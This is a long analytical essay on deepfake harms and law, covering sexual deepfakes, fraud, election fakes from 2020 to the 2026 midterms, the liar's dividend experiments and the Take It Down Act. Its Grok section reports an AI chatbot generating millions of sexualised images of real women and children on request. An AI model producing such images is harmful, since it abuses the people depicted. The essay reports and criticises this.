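Scholars of image-based abuse think the debate went wrong mainly because a fake sex video can do harm without fooling anyone. The likely victims were predictable, given how deepfakes began. Chesney and Citron reasoned that women, already the main victims of cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography, would probably be the main victims of fake sex videos too. The victims already included people who were not famous. Chesney and Citron described a user of the chat service Discord who had made a fake sex video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs on her Instagram and Facebook accounts.

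Chesney and Citron wrote that victims may feel humiliated and frightened, and may lose work because employers search for applicants online and rarely want to take a risk. They added that some makers want to terrorise the person shown more than to gratify themselves. They quoted Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, who said the technology would let the worst misogynist in the world accomplish anything he wanted.

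Lawmakers heard about such victims at the 2019 House hearing but mostly asked about the risk to viewers. The remedies had the same focus, since labels and detectors protect viewers and not the person shown. *The Deepfake Challenge* (Ball, 2024) reports that many American states have passed laws that protect politicians from deepfakes but do little for other citizens, and that other states have legislated only on sexual images.

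The critics can strengthen their case by pointing out that abuse and politics overlap. CIVICUS describes sexualised falsehoods as a threat to democracy because they are used to intimidate women and keep them out of public life. A debate concerned with democracy therefore had good reason to start with cases like that of Ayyub, the Indian journalist Citron described to Congress.

Ntow (2025), in *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, agrees that regulators have overlooked victims but names different ones. Ntow argues that regulatory debate focuses too much on both elections and intimate imagery, and so misses organised criminals who impersonate executives or get past banks' identity checks on customers. Ntow blames the way work is divided among media law, cybersecurity, financial regulation and AI policy, which leaves gaps that criminals can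 exploit. The early debates did cover fraud, as the FTC's voice-cloning workshop and the Chinese industry ministry's orders to Momo show, so the complaint makes more sense as a claim about priorities.

Ntow wants the EU to treat deepfakes used for fraud, impersonation or mass misinformation as high-risk AI, which would require audits and controls instead of only disclosure. Ntow also calls for a legal right to one's own voice and image, and for damages large enough to deter misuse. Because fraudsters won't submit their software for audit, the duties of high-risk status would in practice fall on the companies whose tools they use.

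Ntow's wider lesson is that policymakers act long after researchers understand a problem. A different lesson can be inferred from the scholarship on image-based abuse, which is that security officials and politicians tend to favour threats to states and politicians when they list dangers. Today's safety frameworks for frontier models concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, and someone who accepted this lesson would also check them against the harms people already report. General-purpose systems have joined the older face-swapping tools as a source of image-based abuse. In early 2026, Science Friday discussed how Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was generating images of real people in bikinis without their consent. In Lawfare's *Consent in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles and others discuss whether technical measures can stop AI systems producing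 exploitative content, which is a different problem from helping viewers spot fakes.

### Existing law was mostly enough

Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes deepfakes as a serious but often overstated problem. He does not deny that people use them for sexual images, fraud and propaganda, but he argues that the harms were generally smaller than experts predicted when generative AI became popular in 2022, and that misinformation around the big political events of 2024 mostly came from people lying or sharing things out of context.

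The next premise concerns existing law, which prosecutors used to charge the suspects in many of the best-known cases, including the consultant behind calls to New Hampshire voters in a cloned voice of President Biden. Ball also identifies specific faults in state law. Some states recognise no right of privacy or publicity, some protect only public figures, some do not protect a person's voice, and many let victims sue only if the misuse was commercial. Other states have laws that are too broad, so someone could sue over an AI picture that merely resembles them.

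Ball then distinguishes laws that punish harmful distribution from laws that try to stop fakes from appearing. State legislators introduced more than 300 bills on deepfakes in the 2024 session and enacted several dozen, nearly all of which punish distribution. Ball argues that preventive laws depend on watermarks and metadata that users can often remove, so requiring them would create "the illusion of safety but not the reality of it".

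Ball's resulting proposal is narrow. States would punish people who distribute a digital replica of someone with provable malicious or deceptive intent, and would leave toolmakers alone. Large platforms would have to decide on victims' removal requests within a fixed time, perhaps ten business days, and would keep their legal protection if they complied. Ball would test detection software in one setting where authenticity matters most, documents submitted to the state under penalty of perjury, and would treat a positive result only as a reason to investigate further. Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued earlier in *Deepfake Laws Risk Creating More Problems Than They Solve* that new laws could backfire. The Federalist Society's *Deep Dive Episode 168* is a podcast debate about that paper, and its *Deepfakes* lists Chesney among the speakers.

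Like Chesney and Citron, Ball rejects a flat ban, exempts satire, and attaches conditions to a platform's protection from liability. But Ball would require platforms to answer requests about particular files, while Chesney and Citron would require them to take reasonable steps against illegal use in general.

They also differ over how far victims can rely on the courts. Chesney and Citron agreed that defamation law and laws against impersonation cover many deepfakes. But a victim must first identify the maker, who may have used anonymity software or live abroad, so a law that punishes only provable malice works best when the maker can be found. Suing is also expensive and draws attention to the video. American privacy law fits badly, because a face taken from public photographs isn't a private fact. Local police often lack the training to pursue online abuse.

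Unlike most of the others, Ball applies his reasoning to AI in general. He wrote in October 2024 that many AI risks were speculative, since nobody had observed models that could autonomously design bioweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. He thought this was a reason to be sceptical of costly rules that assume the risks are real, but not a reason to dismiss the risks. He called for laws against deepfakes because that harm had already happened. His argument would therefore treat a speculative risk differently once a case of it had been demonstrated.

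### Where the views part

| Question | How the holders differ | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did the harms come? | Ferrara and CIVICUS see serious dangers as the tools become cheap; Ball and Calvet-Bademunt see less harm than experts predicted | Confirmed cases of each forecast harm, with dates |
| Which harms? | Chesney and Citron expected many kinds; scholars of abuse stress sexual images; Ntow stresses fraud | Comparable counts of victims by type of harm |
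| Do labels and detection work? | Ball doubts the technology; Tech Policy Press doubts that audiences will act on it | Tests on edited files, and studies of people who see labels |
| Can anyone control the tools at source? | Chesney and Citron expected them to spread regardless; Ball would not hold toolmakers liable; Ntow wants mandatory controls | Changes in misuse after a company or government restricted a tool |
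| Does the comparison with general AI hold? | Ball and Calvet-Bademunt address AI models directly; for most others the link is an inference | Whether dangerous capabilities spread as cheaply, and whether their harms can be reversed |

Some of these disagreements are narrower than they look. "Less than experts predicted" and "the harms arrived" can both be true, because Ball compares the harm with the most alarming predictions, while Ferrara looks at what the tools can now do. A fair test of the predictions has to specify which forecast it is testing.

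The question about labels combines doubts about whether the technology works with doubts about whether people will trust it. Chesney and Citron quoted Farid's estimate that forensic technology able to tell real from fake conclusively was decades away, and Ball's worries about watermarks are also technical. Better engineering could resolve these technical doubts, but even a perfect detector would not persuade people who distrust its operator.

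People disagree about the comparison with general AI partly because they disagree about when the law should act. Punishing a fraudster afterwards, as Ball recommends, can compensate the victim and deter other offenders. But it is a poor response to harm too large to repair, so someone who thinks frontier AI could cause such harm has reason to want preventive rules even if they agree with Ball about deepfakes.

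## Elections, foreign propaganda and the denial of real recordings

The 2020 US election passed without the viral deepfake that Adam Schiff had warned the House Intelligence Committee about. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later concluded in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the warnings made that year had not come true.

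Synthetic media did play a small part in the campaign. In September 2020 Facebook removed accounts promoting Peace Data, a sham news site linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. The site's supposed editors had computer-generated faces. These portraits made false accounts look genuine, as the "Katie Jones" picture had on LinkedIn a year earlier, but they were not deepfakes because they impersonated nobody.

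Both of Schiff's forecasts for November 2020 therefore missed their date. Whether they came true late depends on what happened afterwards.

### Zelensky, Slovakia and New Hampshire

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a video on the website of the television channel Ukraine 24 in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head didn't sit right on the body and the voice was too deep. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might try this, and Zelensky replied the same day with a genuine video. Ukrainian forces kept fighting. The fake was crude and the whole country was already watching Zelensky, so the case is weak evidence of how well a better fake of a less famous person would work.

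The Slovak case came closer to the scenario Citron described to Congress, a shocking fake released just before a tight vote. Two days before the parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Ball, who mistakenly calls the election presidential, writes that news outlets debunked the clip immediately but could not spread the correction, because Slovak law forbids media coverage of politics in the 48 hours before an election.

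Progressive Slovakia, Šimečka's party, came second, about five points behind the winner. To have decided the result, the clip would have had to move about one voter in forty from Progressive Slovakia to the winner, or almost one in twenty to other parties or to not voting. That is possible, but the vote totals can't show whether it happened.

In January 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire got a call in a cloned voice of President Biden, discouraging them from voting in the state's primary. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, imposed a $6 million fine on the consultant who had hired him, largely for disguising the number the calls came from. Clark had suggested in 2019 that the government attack voice-clone scams in this way. A New Hampshire jury acquitted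 the consultant of criminal charges in June 2025. Ball had cited those charges as a sign that existing law could handle such cases. The acquittal weakens that argument, though the fine still supports it.

### What the counts from 2024 measured

These three cases became famous because they were striking, so they are a poor guide to how often fakes appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan instead examined all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether each was meant to deceive and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost without AI.

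Half of the 78 cases had no deceptive intent. The largest group was campaign material, and in 19 of those 22 cases the aim was to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that similar content for each of the 39 deceptive cases would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. For the Biden call, they based this on the price of hiring a voice impersonator. They also found that one video in the database featured a hired actor and contained no AI.

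They also cited counts by fact-checkers, who had seen far more cheapfakes than deepfakes. The ratio was seven to one in the News Literacy Project's list for the US election, roughly ten to one at an Indian fact-checker, and over twenty to one in Bangladesh. They argue that people seek out claims that fit what they already believe, so supporters accept crude fakes and even polished ones won't persuade opponents.

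One reason for caution is that the database includes only what reporters noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. The German Marshall Fund's list, which started a few months earlier, has 133 entries. The two authors estimated the costs using their own judgement, and both had predicted before 2024 that AI would not bring a wave of misinformation. They also counted each case once, so a clip seen by fifty people has the same weight as 20,000 phone calls.

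The number of fakes in circulation doesn't show how many votes they changed. A fake changes a vote only if somebody sees it, believes it or is at least moved by it, and then votes differently or stays at home. Calvet-Bademunt cites an Alan Turing Institute finding of no significant evidence that AI altered the results of the 2024 elections in the UK, France, the EU or the US. This counts against the direst warnings, but an effect of half a percentage point couldn't be detected from an election total. Detecting it would take random assignment, for example randomly choosing which phone numbers a robocaller dials and then comparing turnout between the people who were called and those who weren't.

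PolitiFact's review of 2024 has some evidence for each side. The security expert Bruce Schneier said AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. But the political scientist Daniel Schiff thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility, which is a real effect even if nobody changes sides.

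### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, campaigns were buying airtime for AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) describes how researchers at three universities identified them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and confirming suspicious visuals flagged by coders. They had found 33 ads and about $20 million of spending in May, and 164 ads and just under $80 million by 4 September. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports 220 ads and more than $137 million in October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The post-election total was $187 million, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

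The totals measure what sponsors paid to show the ads, not what the AI cost, and they cover any ad that AI generated or enhanced, not only deepfakes. They also undercount such ads. Michael Franz, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, said in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses. Closer searching may partly explain the jump from $50,000, but it could hardly explain an increase of more than 3,000-fold.

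James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the main targets of AI-generated ads. In March 2026 Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an ad in which a lifelike AI version of Talarico recites social media posts he had written years before, according to Reuters (2026). The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in a corner. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, later posted six AI ads mocking him within several days, PolitiFact found. The party's ad is a hard case for any rule against deception, because Talarico wrote the words but never said them on camera.

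Talarico won in Texas, which shows that a large number of deepfakes is not enough to guarantee a candidate's defeat. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, quotes Republican strategists who said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning to use the technology. The headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters goes further than the evidence, because a candidate can win despite losing votes to an ad, and the party that bought most of these ads was having a bad year for many other reasons.

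Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that a campaign before the 2026 midterms used deepfakes of celebrities to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats, and that US intelligence attributed it to Russia. The two lawmakers who described the campaign, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, are both Democrats on intelligence committees. In NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), researchers said Russian groups were reviving familiar tactics, including fabricated claims about candidates and posts that impersonated real news outlets.

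Iranian operatives tried something closer to Schiff's machine-written news. They used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories, and tried to place the stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Much of what the public knows about such operations comes from reports like OpenAI's, which can cover only what a company catches. Tisler (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* that these reports offer a glimpse of how adversaries are changing tactics.

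The government was less able to help than in earlier years. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) cites sources who said that federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the vote. Watts had already found this cooperation too slow in 2019, so it may have become worse since then.

### Wars and crowds

Wartime fakes have reached larger audiences than most election fakes. In May 2025, while India and Pakistan were exchanging strikes, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as fact. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, the BBC's verification team found dozens of fake videos, some AI-generated. The three most viewed had drawn over 100 million views combined. People following a war have little footage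 to compare a clip with, and they welcome news of their own side's victories.

None of this amounts to what Doermann worried about, which was an adversary inventing an event and backing it with matching pictures, video and text. The nearest well-known case is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon in May 2023, a single image with no supporting evidence. US share prices dipped for a few minutes before officials denied the explosion.

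Watts had forecast that fakes would bring crowds into the streets. In November 2023 an audio clip circulated in which London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seemed to disparage Armistice Day and put a pro-Palestinian march ahead of it. Khan, the clip's target, later said that it had almost caused serious disorder, but no riot took place.

A real outbreak came in the summer of 2024, after a 17-year-old killed three girls in the English town of Southport. Riots spread through dozens of towns after people falsely claimed in ordinary text posts that the killer was an asylum seeker and gave him an invented name. Watts's own evidence had been Indian rumours of the same kind. The Southport case suggests that people who are ready to believe a story will do so without video.

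| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coats: adversaries will probably try deepfakes | Russia did, in Ukraine and in the US midterms | Borne out |
| Schiff: viral deepfakes pollute the 2020 election | None in 2020; wide reach in 2026, but no measure of how many people believed the ads | Missed its date; late mark unproven |
| Schiff: Russia releases a deepfake of a candidate in 2020 | Microsoft reported Russian deepfakes of Kamala Harris in 2024, with small audiences | The act came late, without the audience |
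| Schiff: forged audio of two leaders | The Slovak clip paired one party leader with a journalist | Not borne out as worded |
| Schiff: machine-written news from a troll farm | The Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped | Borne out |
| Watts: synthetic media set off crowd violence soon | Khan's near miss; riots that began with text | Not borne out |
| Watts: domestic actors are the greater threat | Domestic groups paid for the AI ads of 2026, but nobody has compared the harm | Fits the spending; harm unmeasured |
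| Doermann: a whole invented event | Single images and clips | Not borne out |

Forecasts that somebody would try a technique proved more reliable than forecasts that it would have a large effect by a given year, but legislators needed the second kind to decide how urgent the problem was.

### Officials who make fakes

Watts's first recommendation in 2019 was a law that would stop American officials and agencies from making or spreading faked content. Congress never enacted one, and officials later made and spread such content. In 2020 the office of Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House, shared a cheapfake, a doctored clip of Joe Biden. In September 2025 President Trump posted an AI-altered video of the Democratic leaders in Congress, one of them in a sombrero and false moustache, which few people could have mistaken for a real press appearance. In January 2026 the White House posted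 a believable, unlabeled picture of a woman arrested after a protest in Minnesota, altered so that she seemed to be crying.

Watts's ban would have covered all three, but probably not the Talarico ad, because a party's campaign committee isn't a government body, even though senators run it. Congress could have passed such a ban at any time since 2019, and the First Amendment would have been less of an obstacle to it than to the state laws that applied to everyone else.

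### State election laws in court

Texas acted first, in 2019. Under its law, anyone who sets out to hurt a candidate or sway the vote commits a crime by making a deceptive video of a real person and releasing it in the last 30 days before polling. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. The law covers only video, so it would not have applied to the Slovak clip or the New Hampshire call. The 30-day window also excludes an ad released in March for a vote in November.

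California's 2019 law covered audio and pictures as well as video for 60 days before an election. But it applied only if the distributor acted with actual malice, and a clear label was a complete defence.

Neither law was tested much in court, and the important litigation arose from the second wave of legislation. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody campaign ad in which Kamala Harris, in a cloned voice, calls herself a diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal and in September signed two laws. One widened the ban on deceptive election content, extended it to 120 days before the vote, let people other than the candidate sue, and required parodies to carry a prominent label. The other required large platforms to remove or label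 deceptive election content that users reported.

Kohls sued the same day. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of the first law, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". A law that singles out speech by its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is such an interest, but reasoned that the law punished speech that caused no proven harm, that the label would have spoiled the joke, and that the state could have relied on counter-speech instead. He struck the law down in August 2025.

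That month he also rejected the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230, so he didn't need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment. Citron had proposed that Congress change Section 230, but Congress left it as it was, and federal law therefore barred the state from putting these duties on platforms. Ball had written in October 2024 that it would not be surprising if courts broadly protected AI-made political speech, and in California they did.

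Minnesota's law has lasted longer. The 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the run-up to an election without the person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The fake has to be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to block it while the case went on, because the law did not threaten Kohls, who had labelled his videos as parody, and Franson had waited well over a year to sue. Neither reason settles whether the law is constitutional. X filed its own challenge in April 2025, relying on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment.

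One of the experts for the state's defence, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, used ChatGPT to help draft his declaration, which cited articles that did not exist. Provinzino excluded the declaration.

The California rulings come from a trial court and bind no other state, but the contrast with Minnesota suggests that a narrower law has a better chance of surviving. Minnesota's definition excludes obvious parody, which kept the first challenger out of court. A narrower law also covers less of the 2026 advertising, however. By October, more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclaimer, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws, and no federal rule requires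 a disclaimer.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron predicted that wrongdoers would exploit public awareness of fakes to deny genuine recordings. For example, suppose a viewer thinks that one damaging recording in 100 is forged, that innocent people always deny a forgery, and that guilty people deny a genuine recording half the time. After a denial, the viewer should put the chance of forgery at about 2 percent. If the viewer has read a great deal about deepfakes and thinks one recording in five is forged, the same denial should bring that estimate to about 33 percent.

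In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians benefit from denying real scandals. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched a video of it instead. Most participants were then randomly shown one of three responses, in which the politician said nothing, claimed that nobody can tell what is true any more ("informational uncertainty"), or blamed his opponents for the story ("oppositional rallying"). Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for or donate to him.

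| Scandal shown as | Claim of uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant gain | +0.14 |

The figures give the change in support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing. Political psychologists usually consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, and a false denial cut that to 32 to 34 percent. A denial also worked better than an apology.

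These results support half of the original idea. False denials worked, but mainly against written stories, where deepfakes are irrelevant. Schiff and colleagues also found no consistent fall in belief in the scandal, and generally no loss of trust in the media. The calculation above can't be the whole explanation, because it only accounts for changes in what people believe. Some participants seem to have accepted the denial as a reason to stay loyal. The finding on media trust is also a mild reason to doubt the fear, reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), that voters will come to distrust everything.

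The video result may be out of date, however. The last experiment ran in November 2022, before most people had used an image or video generator. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent between the two video experiments, and the only significant gain from denying a video appeared in the second. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes may explain this, as may the partisan mood just after the 2022 midterms. The design also limits what the experiments can show about real campaigns. The researchers invented the denials, chose politicians who had left office, cropped out news logos and measured support straight after a single exposure. In a real scandal journalists check the denial, and in another of their experiments fact-checking could eliminate the gains.

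Politicians were dismissing real images and recordings as fake before deepfakes existed. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, called images of police violence in Catalonia "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of his own slurs "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed them. AI has made such denials more plausible. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was AI-made, though thousands of people attended and many filmed it. A year later he said that a video of a bag falling from a White House window was probably AI, after his own staff had treated it as real. He also joked that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

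The most serious case is from Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months after a stroke. At New Year 2019, his government released a video to show that he was well. Opponents called it a deepfake, and Schiff and colleagues write that the allegation helped to spur a failed military coup a week later. No one has shown that the video was fake. The coup attempt is the closest recorded case to the violence that Watts forecast, but it happened five months before he testified and was spurred partly by doubt about a video that was probably real.

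### Persuasion by conversation

AI can also sway voters by talking to them directly, perhaps more effectively than a forged recording could. In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), a Republican operative predicted that AI agents would phone voters to win them over. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, expects the data that AI companies gathered in 2026 to help aim later ads at very specific audiences. Consultants are also trying to influence what chatbots say about their clients, since one in five voters in a survey cited by Xinhua planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and others at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested how popular chatbots handle election falsehoods. The chatbots consistently argued against conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their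 own.

Campaigns' plans to use conversational AI don't show that it works, and voters can hang up on an AI caller, so the danger may not have simply moved from forgery to conversation. Conversational AI faces the same limit that Kapoor and Narayanan described for fakes, which are cheap to make but still have to find an audience. Daepp and colleagues likewise found that social context limits how far AI-made propaganda spreads, and that influencers and consultants often make their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations.

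The two methods also have different effects. A fake confession damages one person at one moment, and a quick rebuttal can limit the damage, as Zelensky's did. A good argument about taxes can't be rebutted as fake. The state laws on election deepfakes don't apply to it, and any law that did would restrict political argument itself, which the First Amendment protects even more firmly than parody.

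## Sexual images and fraud

Sexual deepfakes were already hurting people while Congress was asking what fakes might do to the 2020 election. Fraud with cloned voices had apparently just begun. Neither harm needs a large audience. A fraudster only has to fool one employee, and a fake sex video can do harm even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### What people knew in 2019

Citron told Congress about a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, which reached millions of phones, according to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript. The next day, people circulated it with rape threats, her home address and the suggestion that she was available for sex. Citron (2019) added in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record* that for weeks Ayyub couldn't write and could barely eat. Ayyub also came to fear being photographed in public, because someone might use the picture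 to make another fake.

Denny Heck asked whether this would have been a crime in the United States. Citron answered that cyberstalking laws require repeated conduct by the same person, whereas in a mob one person posts a screenshot, another the address, and a third the words "I am available". She agreed that whoever made the video would probably not face prosecution. She and the law professor Mary Anne Franks were drafting a model law against harmful impersonations, but Citron warned that victims might suffer for years before the law caught up.

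In Deeptrace's survey that summer, Ajder and colleagues used Google and links on deepfake forums to find nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography, which held 13,254 videos. They found 802 more by searching the ten most popular mainstream pornography sites for the word "deepfake". These pornographic videos made up 96 percent of the survey's total, and most of the rest came from YouTube channels that specialised in deepfakes. Four of the pornographic sites had together drawn more than 134 million views.

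The survey is less reliable on who the victims were. Ajder and colleagues took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database of mostly well-known people. They reported that 99 percent of the women worked in entertainment, but this method would have missed most former girlfriends and schoolmates, who rarely have entries. Such women were targeted too. Citron's written testimony mentions a member of the original Reddit forum who wanted to make a sex video of his ex-girlfriend and asked whether 30 photographs would be enough.

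Ten days after the House hearing, an app called DeepNude went on sale. It was an early nudifier, an AI tool that turns ordinary pictures of people into nude or sexual ones, and it worked only on women. Its sellers claimed 95,464 active users that month. In October Ajder complained to Tech Times (2019) that the debate was all about politics, fraud and a near-term threat, while many people were forgetting a harm women were already suffering.

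### Schoolchildren

Nudifiers later became common in schools. The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in 2024. One in eight knew someone who had been the target of a deepfake nude, and one in 17 said they had been a target themselves. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated, from surveys in 11 countries, that at least 1.2 million children had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year.

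These figures can't be compared directly with Deeptrace's, because Deeptrace counted videos on public websites. Pupils who make a fake of a classmate usually send it to each other by phone, so such a count misses it. Surveys can pick up these cases, but only if children know about the image and are willing to report it.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, which xAI also owns. In late 2025 anyone on X could ask that account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women and children.

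Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had sued in 2023, made a separate estimate.

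| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1–7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of all images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

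Both teams used AI models to sort the pictures, and the newspaper checked a selection by hand. The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so its total is not limited to nudes. The Center did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may therefore show invented people, or users who edited photographs of themselves.

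The Center estimated that there were more than 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from the 101 it found in its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total it scaled up to, about 4.6 million images. Because of chance variation in a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000, and even the lower number is appalling.

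For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those were videos, and generally more explicit than a bikini picture, so the counts don't measure the same thing. But visitors had to seek out that forum, while Grok posted its pictures on a mainstream social network, often in reply to a post by the woman pictured.

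X limited image generation on the account to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said it would block requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then refused most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted.

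Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and other governments opened investigations. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". On 3 December 2026, eleven months after the images appeared, the European Commission still had not decided its case against X. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules on AI or only to enforce the old ones.

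British enforcement has also moved slowly. In September, Ofcom (2026) told platforms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The regulator was also looking into Grok, but its October update on X dealt largely with hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

In the United States, victims sued xAI. One plaintiff says her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph taken when she was 11. The suit alleges that xAI reported the original photograph to the national clearinghouse for such material but not the images Grok made from it, and did not answer when police asked for the generated images. In July xAI sued one of its own users, who faced criminal charges, and asked a court to make him cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits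 against the company. It said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and its reports had led to at least 244 arrests. Mike Masnick, who described both cases on the blog Techdirt, usually thinks the law should hold users responsible rather than platforms, but he found it odd for a company to sue a customer for using a tool in a way the company had enabled.

### From state laws to the Take It Down Act

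Virginia was the first state to act. From 1 July 2019, its law on non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude images created or shared without the subject's consent) also covered "falsely created" pictures and videos. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant meant to coerce, harass or intimidate, so the law may not cover someone who shares a fake to entertain friends.

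California's law, signed that October, let victims sue anyone who made or knowingly shared a sexual deepfake. Labelling a video as fake is a defence under the state's election law but not under this one, which makes sense because a label doesn't undo the harm to the woman shown.

By 2026 almost every state had criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress took longer. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the Take It Down Act in 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025.

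The Act has two main parts. The criminal part, which took effect at once, makes it an offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or computer-made. A forgery counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real image. If the image shows an adult, the publisher must also have intended or caused harm, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Making a fake and keeping it is not an offence under the Act, although threatening to publish one is.

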